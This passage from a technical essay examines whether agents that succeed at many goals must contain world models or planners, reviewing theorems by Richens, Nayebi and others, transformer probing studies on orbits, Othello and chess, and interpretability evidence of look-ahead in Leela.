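Variety in the goals is not enough if they all concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove this for such *myopic* goals in environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that a policy can be optimal for every myopic goal without placing any bound on any transition probability, beyond the obvious one that it lies between 0 and 1.

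To see the construction, consider a robot that moves between two rooms and has a blue button and a red button. Its goal is always to be in a particular room at the next step. The policy presses blue when the goal is the other room and red when the goal is the room it is in. Here are three environments in which this policy is optimal:

| Environment | Chance of changing rooms after blue | Chance of changing rooms after red |
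|---|---|---|
| Working buttons | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Disconnected buttons, slow conveyor | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Disconnected buttons, fast conveyor | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the buttons are disconnected, a conveyor moves the robot with the same probability whichever button the robot presses. Every choice is equally good, so any policy is optimal. The conveyor's probability can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so someone who knows only the policy can't bound it any more tightly than that.

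The proof in the appendix applies to any environment. For a myopic goal, the best action is the one most likely to lead into the set of target states, so an optimal policy needs only a list of the best action for each starting state and each set of targets. If we replace the environment with one in which all actions have the same effects, every action ties, so any such policy is still optimal, whatever transition probabilities we choose.

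A small change removes the ties that the proof seems to rely on. Suppose the buttons work 1 percent of the time, and otherwise the conveyor changes the robot's room with probability 0.5. The chance of changing rooms is then 0.503 after blue and 0.496 after red. The policy is now strictly better than any alternative, even though the buttons have little effect. With a conveyor probability of 0.95, these chances become 0.949 and 0.942, and the best policy stays the same.

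The number of goals makes no difference. An environment with 20 states has 2²⁰ sets of target states, and so more than a million goals about the next state, but a policy could be optimal for all of them from every starting point. The same construction covers goals of *eventually* reaching a state. If actions have no effect and every state is reachable, any policy eventually reaches the target state, as the random walk does in a maze.

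A myopic policy still contains some information about its environment. In the two-room example, the chance of changing rooms can't be 0.2 after blue and 0.9 after red, because the policy would then press red to reach the other room. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from the policy. This is true of each individual probability, but the policy does reveal how the actions rank. That ranking is enough to choose the next button, but not to predict where the robot will be after ten moves or to decide whether a route with an unreliable step is worth the risk. Richens and colleagues also prove that competence at goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence does require a predictive model.

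### When one answer is almost always right

Even with long-term goals, a test is easy if the policy can guess the answers. Nayebi tests policies with bets. The policy receives a history and a planned series of actions, and answers whether a particular event will follow. If the event has probability p, the better answer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The *margin* m is the distance between p and one half. A policy that gives the worse answer with probability w has a regret of

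δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Always giving the worse answer yields a score only 3.9 percent below the best achievable score when p is 0.51, but 89 percent below it when p is 0.9.

Now suppose that "yes" is right in 98 percent of the bets. A policy that always answers "yes" has an average regret of only 2 percent, if every outcome is certain, and less if it isn't. It knows nothing about the environment except that "yes" is usually right. The table shows how this policy does on different tests, assuming in each case that "yes" is the better answer in all the remaining bets:

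| Share of bets where "no" is better | Chance of the event in those bets | Average regret of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 49% | 2% |
| 30% | 20% | 22.5% |

In the first two rows, "no" is rarely the better answer. In the third, it is better half the time but only by a tiny margin, so a policy that ignores the question loses almost nothing. It loses a lot only on the last test.

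Nayebi therefore requires the evaluation to be *non-degenerate*. For some margin γ > 0 and share η > 0, "yes" must be better by at least γ in at least a share η of the bets, and the same must hold for "no". Nayebi says this requirement is meant to avoid the constant policies that undermine the good regulator theorem.

The condition alone doesn't exclude them, however. The test in the first row satisfies it with η = 0.02, and "yes" every time still gets 98 percent of the best score. What matters is how much regret the theorem permits. From the formula above, a policy that always gives the same answer has an average regret of at least

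η × 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

If each answer is better by at least 0.3 in at least 30 percent of the bets, this comes to 22.5 percent, so a theorem that permits 10 percent regret excludes constant answers. If η is 0.02, the permitted regret has to be below 2 percent to exclude them.

### Conditions on the test

These results give three conditions to add to the conjecture's premise:

1. There are several goals, and for any two situations that the policy is supposed to tell apart, at least one goal requires different actions.
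2. The goals include sub-goals that the policy must achieve in sequence, so that ranking the actions for the next step isn't enough.
3. Each possible answer is better by a clear margin in a substantial share of the tests, and the permitted regret is lower than the regret of any constant policy.

Anyone who knows the environments can check all three conditions without looking inside a policy. These conditions don't replace the earlier ones. A large enough lookup table can still pass a test that meets all three, and so can a short reactive rule if the right answer is always in view.

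The published theorems measure the length of a goal differently, which matters when combining them. Richens and colleagues count sub-goals, while Nayebi counts attempts at a particular transition, and n attempts correspond to 2n + 1 sub-goals. Nayebi calls the case of a single attempt myopic, but it isn't the same as a goal about the next state. A policy that bets optimally on one attempt reveals whether the transition probability is above or below one half. But if every transition in the environment has a probability below one half, a policy can make all of these bets optimally by always predicting failure.

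### Networks that predict orbits without the law of gravity

Trained networks can also perform very well on a narrow task without learning the rules behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 observed positions. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each next position. On solar systems it had not seen, it achieved an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

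Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After further training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, and three of them didn't include distance. In one of the five, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law in every sample.

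Part of this test may be unfair to the network. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a record of positions contains very little evidence about that mass. This doesn't explain why the formulas also got the distance wrong.

Vafa and colleagues ran a broader test that doesn't depend on the force law, training the network on 100 small artificial tasks. In each task, the right answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for very similar ones.

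The same researchers got clearer results with the board game Othello. They trained five types of network on 20 million games to predict the next move, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90 percent of the time. They then tested whether each network, when trained on a new task, treated two games alike if they had reached the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703, while one with no Othello training scored 0.708. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. The original training had rewarded the networks only for predicting the next move, and the information they could use on new tasks was roughly what that prediction required.

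These networks predict sequences and don't steer anything, so they aren't direct counterexamples to the naive statement. The tests also measure what a network uses when it learns something new, and the network may store information it doesn't use. The results are still good evidence that near-perfect performance on one task doesn't guarantee a general model of whatever produced the data. The missing structure also had practical consequences, since networks that scored better on these measures were better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which color had more pieces.

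*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up on the orbital result and reports that a transformer does learn a Newtonian model if its design and training build in a few general assumptions, including that nearby positions should have similar internal representations and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. How many past positions the network can use determines which model it learns.

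This explains how to get the structure, but we still can't infer the structure from performance. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton derived them from forces, and both accounts predict the same positions. Accurate predictions of orbits therefore can't show which of the two a network has learned. A theorem could restrict the policy class to networks with suitable assumptions built in, but applying it to a system would then require knowing that the system's design meets that restriction, as well as knowing its score.

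A narrow environment can also hide what a policy is aiming for. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agents tended to run past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score in every training level, so good training performance could not show which goal an agent had, or whether it represented a goal at all.

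## Requiring competence on many goals: what has been proved

A policy that is good at goals with several steps must contain information about how its environment responds to actions. Richens and colleagues proved this by describing a procedure that works out the environment's transition probabilities from the policy's choices. The procedure uses only these choices, not the policy's internal structure, so the theorem applies to policies of any design. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that the policy plans or stores a model as a separate part.

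### Betting on a sticky door

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door. Each time it pushes the door, it gets through with probability 0.3. Someone gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- light a green lamp, then push the door ten times and get through at most twice;
- light a red lamp, then push the door ten times and get through more than twice.

After each push the robot returns to the door, with no time limit. It can't influence its luck, so only its choice of lamp matters. If it chooses well, the lamp's color shows whether the probability of more than two successes is above one half.

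Richens and colleagues build their goals from sub-goals of this kind. A sub-goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is one sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The goal about the door has depth 21 because it has one sub-goal for the lamp and two for each attempt (push the door, then end up in the required room).

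The theorem has four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The policy observes the complete state and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The number δ is its failure rate.

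With δ = 0.1, for example, if the best policy achieves a goal 60 percent of the time, this one must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time. For a transition with true probability p, the policy's choices then determine an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, the limit is about 0.07. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. For a policy with δ = 0.9, the limit also falls to about 0.07, but at depth 901.

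The bound is weak for rare events. If p = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, which is five times p. A policy can therefore meet the premise even if we can learn almost nothing from its choices about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

### Working out a probability by hand

To estimate the probability of getting through the door, the procedure changes the limit in the goal and watches for the policy to change lamps. With ten attempts and a true probability of 0.3, the chances are:

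| Limit | Chance of staying within it | Chance of exceeding it | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 success | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
| At most 2 successes | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| At most 3 successes | 0.650 | 0.350 | Green |
| At most 4 successes | 0.850 | 0.150 | Green |

The policy switches from red to green between "at most 2" and "at most 3". The procedure takes the first limit at which the policy chooses green, subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. The robot doesn't have to push the door, because the procedure uses only its first action.

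An optimal policy would switch at the same place for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35, so 3/10 would have been a better estimate. The half matters less with more attempts. With 100, the policy switches at 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

The policy doesn't have to be optimal. If it lit the green lamp for "at most 2", it would succeed with probability 0.383 instead of 0.617, a failure rate of 38 percent. Any policy with a lower failure rate must switch in the same place. A policy can choose the wrong lamp only when the two lamps' chances of success are close. For an optimal policy, the switching point is the median number of successes, so the chance of reaching it and the chance of not exceeding it are both at least 0.5. A failure rate of δ lowers this minimum to (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or 0.474 when δ = 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an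 average, gives the error bound.

The goals become unwieldy as the number of attempts grows. Ten attempts have 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, and the goal has to list each one under one lamp or the other. Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure with a weaker guarantee. When failure is more likely than success, the policy has to choose between ten failures in a row and some number of successes in a row. Ten failures have probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, two successes have probability 0.09, and three have probability 0.027. The policy therefore chooses the successes until the goal requires three of them, and the estimate is about 0.28. The last comparison is so close that a policy with a failure rate of 5 percent could choose either way.

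### Recovering a model from agents known to have one

Richens and colleagues tried the simpler procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and queried them about goals with depth settings from 10 to 600.

More training and deeper goals both made the recovered model more accurate. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 at the lowest depth setting and 0.155 at the highest. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, and had already reached 0.032 at a depth setting of 100.

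The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the procedure. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. When a probability of 0.2 is estimated from 100 tries, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03, so the agents' own knowledge could hardly have been much more accurate than what the procedure recovered.

All the agents violated the theorem's premise, because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked because their average regret was low. The average error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth the agents could handle, as the theorem's bound does.

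However, each agent was built to estimate a model of the transition probabilities from its training data and use it to calculate the best action. The procedure had no access to these estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can recover a model from behavior. The experiment provides no evidence about what happens inside agents trained without a model.

### Policies that choose at random

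A policy could try to hide what it knows by randomizing. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its lamp, it succeeds half the time whatever the limit is, since exactly one of the two outcomes will occur. No policy can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals, measured against the best policy, is at most 50 percent. Its choices reveal nothing about the door.

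In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that this is the only obstacle. For any failure rate below one half, a policy that randomizes still reveals the transition probabilities, though less precisely. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error is at most 0.12 for a policy that randomizes and at most 0.07 for one that never does.

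Cifuentes also requires competence at fewer goals. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that are competent at all goals of depth n, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n. Cifuentes requires competence only at goals of width 2, where width is the number of parts that make up a goal. The number of these goals grows only exponentially, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

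Nayebi allows random choices too, and replaces the worst-case failure rate with the average regret over all transitions and limits. This is closer to what developers measure. Write N for the number of attempts and δ̄ for the average regret. Nayebi's bound is

average error ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The margin γ is a number between 0 and one half that anyone applying the theorem is free to choose. The proof learns nothing from bets whose odds are within γ of even, because a wrong answer there costs so little. The first term allows for those bets, and the second for wrong answers to the rest.

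For γ = 0.3, c is 0.75 and t is 2. With 400 attempts and an average regret of 3 percent, the terms before the last sum to 2/20 + 0.03/0.75 = 0.14, and the last term adds about 0.01, so the bound is about 0.15.

More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. Even with the best choice of γ, the limit never falls below the average regret, here 0.03. Because the premise limits only the average, a policy could be completely wrong about 3 percent of the transitions and right about all the others, and no increase in depth would reveal which ones it had wrong. Under Richens and colleagues' worst-case premise, by contrast, any failure rate below 100 percent allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

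### When part of the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues' proof covers only environments without hidden state. Wentworth's requirement that a framework be able to represent the everyday world rules out such environments. Nayebi shows that hidden state changes what can be inferred from a policy's bets.

Suppose a sealed box contains a lamp, and pressing any button turns it on permanently. The lamp is either red or green. In one kind of box it is red with probability 0.6, and in another with probability 0.9. A tester can name any set of possible observations and ask the policy to bet on whether the next observations will fall in that set. In both kinds of box, the better answer is "yes" exactly when the set includes seeing red every time. An optimal policy therefore makes the same bets in both, so nobody can work out from its bets whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

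The robot's bets revealed a probability because the robot could push the door again, and the number of successes in ten attempts depends on the exact odds. The lamp's color never changes, so further attempts at the same box provide no new evidence.

Nayebi's solution is to compare each event with lotteries whose odds are known. The policy chooses whether to win if the lamp is red or to win with probability 0.05, then 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. An optimal policy prefers the lamp to six of these ten lotteries in the first kind of box and to nine in the second, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.9. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most

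2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, this is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of 1 percent raises the typical error to 0.15. A single lottery at even odds amounts to the original bet, and the limit on the typical error is then 0.5 even for an optimal policy.

These lotteries test the policy's probabilities almost directly. A policy that passes can forecast, so it isn't surprising that one can recover forecasts from it. The result is more useful for examining an agent than as evidence that ordinary success requires forecasting.

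### What a policy has to remember

A policy in a partly hidden environment may need to act differently in situations that look the same. Nayebi's memory theorem gives a lower bound on the policy's regret when its memory doesn't distinguish them. Two histories can end in the same observation even though the right answer to some bet is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, each by a margin of at least γ. If the policy's memory is the same after both, it answers "yes" with the same probability each time, so it is wrong half the time on average over the two histories, whatever that probability is. For γ = 0.3, a wrong answer loses at least 75 percent of the best score, so the policy's average regret on such pairs is at least 37.5 percent.

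If the policy confuses the two histories in a fifth of all test cases, its average regret over the whole test is at least 7.5 percent, so a policy with lower regret must confuse them in fewer cases.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) varies the environment instead of the goal, and is therefore closer to the naive statement. As Richens and colleagues describe the result, an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

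Causal knowledge goes beyond transition probabilities. A thermostat's sensor reading and the room's temperature normally rise and fall together. An agent can plan in that room if it knows the probability of each combination of temperature and reading after each action. Those probabilities don't show whether the temperature drives the reading or the reverse, which matters when someone holds a candle under the sensor. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

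Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves some causal questions open. In an example from Nayebi, a machine has two buttons, and its light comes on half the time whichever one you press. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides the result, and the other button would have given the same result. In another, the other button would have given the opposite result. The two versions have identical transition probabilities, so success at goals of this kind can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

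In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent is told which change has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, so the agent must infer from experience which environment it is in. For example, a robot might work in two warehouses that have identical junctions. The loading bay is to the left of the junction in one warehouse and to the right in the other, and the only clue is a sign near the entrance. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot's policy is close enough to optimal in both warehouses, the robot must reach the junction with different memories in each.

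How close depends on the probability of reaching the junction, the number of steps to get there, the discount on later rewards, and the reward lost by a wrong turn. Suppose every nearly optimal policy reaches the junction at step ten with probability at least 0.9, each step reduces the value of a reward by 1 percent, and a wrong turn loses 0.5 in reward. A policy that falls short of the optimum by at most 0.05 must then have memories that differ by at least 0.75 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

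This result concerns memory inside the policy, so it is closer to a claim about structure than the extraction theorem is. But a policy can satisfy it by remembering one bit, "left" or "right".

Yamin and colleagues' other theorem recovers the transition probabilities from memory, but its premise is much stronger. It assumes that the memory is sufficient to estimate the values of a family of extra goals. These values are predictions about the next state, so the premise already contains most of the conclusion. It also explains why single-step goals are enough here, even though myopic goals revealed nothing about any individual probability. The values show how much better one action is than another, which can't be learned from the agent's choices alone.

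### Information from a single reward

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object to the goals that Richens and colleagues use. They write that the class "feels unnatural", and prefer the standard approach in reinforcement learning, where a policy maximizes the total of a numerical reward. (Their paper is a revised version of *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*.)

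The objection is fair for the door example, since nobody needs a robot that can bet on every possible number of successes. But some ordinary decisions have the same form. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer, and the better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work. However, one decision shows only whether that probability is above or below some threshold, and the theorem needs a series of such decisions.

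Harwood and colleagues instead ask how much you can learn about an environment from an optimal policy for one reward. They consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and assume that nothing is known about the transition probabilities at first. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ such policies. If you swap the effects of two actions in some state, the optimal policy swaps those actions too, so by symmetry each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰, which gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information about the environment.

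An optimal policy for one reward provides only 46 bits of information about an environment that takes 1,900 independent probabilities to describe, or about one bit for every 41 probabilities. This fits the earlier finding that narrow goals require little knowledge.

The same 46 bits are enough to write the policy down as a list of one action for each state. A policy can therefore contain all the information in the theorem and still be only a 20-row table.

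Nayebi lists one more 2026 paper on recovering models in fully observed environments, Khetarpal and colleagues' *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*.

### Applying the lookup-table test

A lookup table copied from a nearly optimal policy, with a row for each combination of goal and history, can meet the premises of the extraction theorem. A complete table would be infinite because the goals have no deadline, but a finite table that covers long enough runs can come arbitrarily close to the original policy's success rates.

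The procedure recovers the same model from the table as from the original policy, although the table never uses it, so the table doesn't refute the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they prove the existence of "a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use". The other theorems survive in similar ways:

| Result | What the policy must have | How a table provides it |
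|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes | Choices that determine the transition probabilities | Its rows contain those choices |
| Nayebi, on memory | Different memories for histories that need opposite bets | It records the whole history |
| Yamin and colleagues, on memory | Different memories in environments that need different actions | It records the whole history |
| Harwood and colleagues | Information about the environment in the choice of actions | It lists the optimal actions |

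One of Nayebi's results is that if two policies have vanishing regret and neither stores more than its bets require, their memories must match except for labels. This excludes a table that records whole histories, because it stores far more than its bets require. But a policy could store only the required memory and look up its answer in a table indexed by that memory, so this result doesn't imply planning either.

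Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that no training method can avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works. This applies even to the table, because whoever fills in its rows needs to know how the environment works too. If a domain is too complicated for anyone to learn its dynamics, no system can be reliably good at these goals there, whatever its internal structure.

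Finding out whether a policy uses a stored model requires a different kind of test, such as changing part of the policy and seeing what else changes. Suppose a planner stores 0.3 as the probability of getting through the door. If someone changes that number to 0.6, the planner's switching point moves from 3 to 6, and the planner may also start choosing routes that go through the door. To move the table's switching point from 3 to 6, someone has to change the table's answers for limits of 3, 4 and 5 separately, and these changes don't affect its routes.

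Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use tests of this kind. Richens and colleagues warn that using them to prove that a model exists may be circular, because a policy that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model. This is less of a concern if the question is whether a policy *uses* information that other evidence shows it contains.

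A length limit may not close the gap, because the table can be shorter than the planner. A table for every goal of a given depth would be enormous, but the proof uses only a few goals for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and ten bets on each require 20,000 one-bit answers. Another 400 three-bit rows can show which way to go from each state to reach any other. The whole table takes 21,200 bits, about a fifth of the 100,000-bit planner in the earlier example, so any limit that allows that planner also allows the table.

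The table can be shorter still, because the ten answers about each transition change only once, from red to green, so the policy can store just the switching point. Each switching point has 11 possible values, which fit in four bits, so all 2,000 take 8,000 bits. Dividing a switching point by ten gives roughly the probability of that transition. The compressed table is therefore an explicit world model, which suggests that a length limit combined with many goals could force a policy to store one.

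The compressed policy still doesn't plan. It chooses a lamp by comparing one stored number with the limit in the goal. If it may choose at random, it doesn't need the 400 rows of directions, because without a deadline it can reach the door by a random walk, as in the mazes. It would do badly at many other goals of the same depth, but it succeeds at every goal that the proof uses. Each of those goals tests one transition over and over, so the policy never has to combine what it knows about two different transitions to find a route.

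## Testing the statement against policies trained to imitate planners

Unlike the policy that only stores switching points, a distilled policy may do well at tasks that seem to require planning. To make one, researchers run a planner on many situations, record its choices, train a network to reproduce them, and discard the planner. The network is far smaller than a complete table, handles situations outside its training data, and runs no explicit search. If it contains no planner either, it is the hardest counterexample to exclude. But a new planner may have formed inside the network during training, and researchers can't tell from the network's moves alone.

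### From planner to network

Chess provides the clearest examples. An engine such as Stockfish tries out moves, replies and further moves, evaluates the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled Stockfish 16 in five steps:

1. They downloaded 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions.
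2. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, allowing it 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.
3. They divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins, so that each estimate became one of 128 labels.
4. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the label from the position and the move.
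5. To play, they ran the network on every legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. A list of the training labels, at seven bits each, would take about 13 gigabytes and would not cover any other position. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a complete table is possible only in principle. A list would also have failed on most of the 10,000 puzzles in one test, because only 1.33 percent of them began from a position in the training data. The network found the whole solution to 95.4 percent of the puzzles.

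Ruoss and colleagues also trained some networks to evaluate positions instead of moves, and others to name Stockfish's preferred move directly. To choose a move with a network that evaluates positions, a program needs the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move. The complete policy therefore contains a world model and a search one move deep, like the rules for the delivery truck. A network that names a move needs neither, so it is the cleaner counterexample to the conjecture.

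The researchers still used Stockfish to help the network finish winning games. The training labels for a checkmate in three moves and one in five were both 100 percent, so training didn't teach the network to prefer the faster win. The network also has no record of its previous moves, so it can switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In games against people and bots, whenever the network's five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent, the researchers checked those predictions with Stockfish and played the move it ranked highest.

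### What search still adds

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player with a lead of 400 points should score about ten points for every point its opponent scores.

In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 when its network guided a search, and 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero also combine a network with a search. The search examines promising moves more often than others, and training adjusts the network to predict how often the search visited each move, so the network is a distilled imitation of a planner, the search.

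Ruoss and colleagues rated several of these programs in one tournament:

| Program | Network that names a move | Network that evaluates positions or moves | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 and its imitation | not rated | 2299 | 2711 |

With these ratings, Stockfish should score about 91 percent against the network that imitates it. The network earned a much higher rating in fast games against people on Lichess: 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, because nobody has tested such a network at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

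Miłosz and colleagues regard a newer Leela network as the strongest of this kind. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it on games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes before each move. It has 191 million parameters and is rated 2374 when it picks a move directly, or 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move. The higher rating is level with that of AlphaZero's search in the table and about 390 points below that of Leela's search, although the ratings come from different tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings for the complete engines, 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but on a separate scale.

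Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why imitation falls short. First, the number of times a search visits a move is only a rough guide to how well that move works for a player who can't search afterward. Second, the training games come from a player that searches, so the weaker network reaches positions its teacher would have avoided. They continued the network's training with games it played against itself without search, which added about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8.

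Long solutions are especially hard to find without search. Before the extra training, the network solved 99.9 percent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6 percent with a checkmate in three, and 58.0 percent with a checkmate in five.

As with reactive rules, someone defending the conjecture could use this gap to set a theorem's performance threshold above the level that searchless networks reach, or could require success in tasks with long solutions. Some policies, such as the search engines, can meet these conditions. But the theorem would then not apply to a system that plays at master level, and the threshold would have to rise whenever someone trained a better network.

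The threshold would also have to cover the whole game. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzles alone, its accuracy on their main set rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points.

### Looking for a planner inside Leela

Deciding whether a network plans requires a definition of planning that doesn't require a separate search program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it chooses actions. This definition fits Dovetail's idea of structure better than it fits Wentworth's, because it allows the model and the search to share parts of a network.

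The depth of a network provides indirect evidence about whether it looks ahead. A network can carry out at most one step of a sequential calculation per layer, so looking further ahead may require more layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of parameters but different depths. Networks with two layers solved 55 percent of the test puzzles and those with four layers solved 41 percent, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved about 80 percent. But a deep network could also use its layers to apply one heuristic after another.

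Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a network more directly in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used an older Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained on the search results of an earlier model. Every layer has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can change the numbers for one square and see how the network's choice of move changes.

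Starting from 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They counted each side's moves separately, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct first move.
2. Alter the board slightly so that a different move becomes best, and run the network on that board.
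3. Copy the numbers for one square at one layer from the second run into the first.
4. Let the first run continue, and see how far the probability of the correct move falls.

In layer 10, copying the numbers for the square where the *third* move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

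The researchers then looked at how information travels between squares. One part of the network often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting this single link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In another experiment, they blocked the links that carry information from the third move's destination to the squares the moved piece could reach next, which should hide the consequences of the third move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions.

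A simple classifier also identified the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network. This shows only that the information is present, but the other experiments show that the network uses it.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in hard puzzles, but not of a complete planner. The researchers kept only 2.5 percent of the puzzles they started with, choosing ones where look-ahead was likely. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which choosing between plans requires. The square of the opponent's reply also mattered much less than the square of the third move, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

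*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The classifier still found some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy, and Cruz suggests that this is close to the network's limit. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The link Jenner and colleagues found came from a component that mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. When all three moves landed on different squares, altering any one such component had little effect.

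Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. Altering the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. A system that compared plans would do this, but so would a system with a separate heuristic for each kind of attack, if disabling one heuristic let another determine the move.

### Solutions that the network finds and rejects

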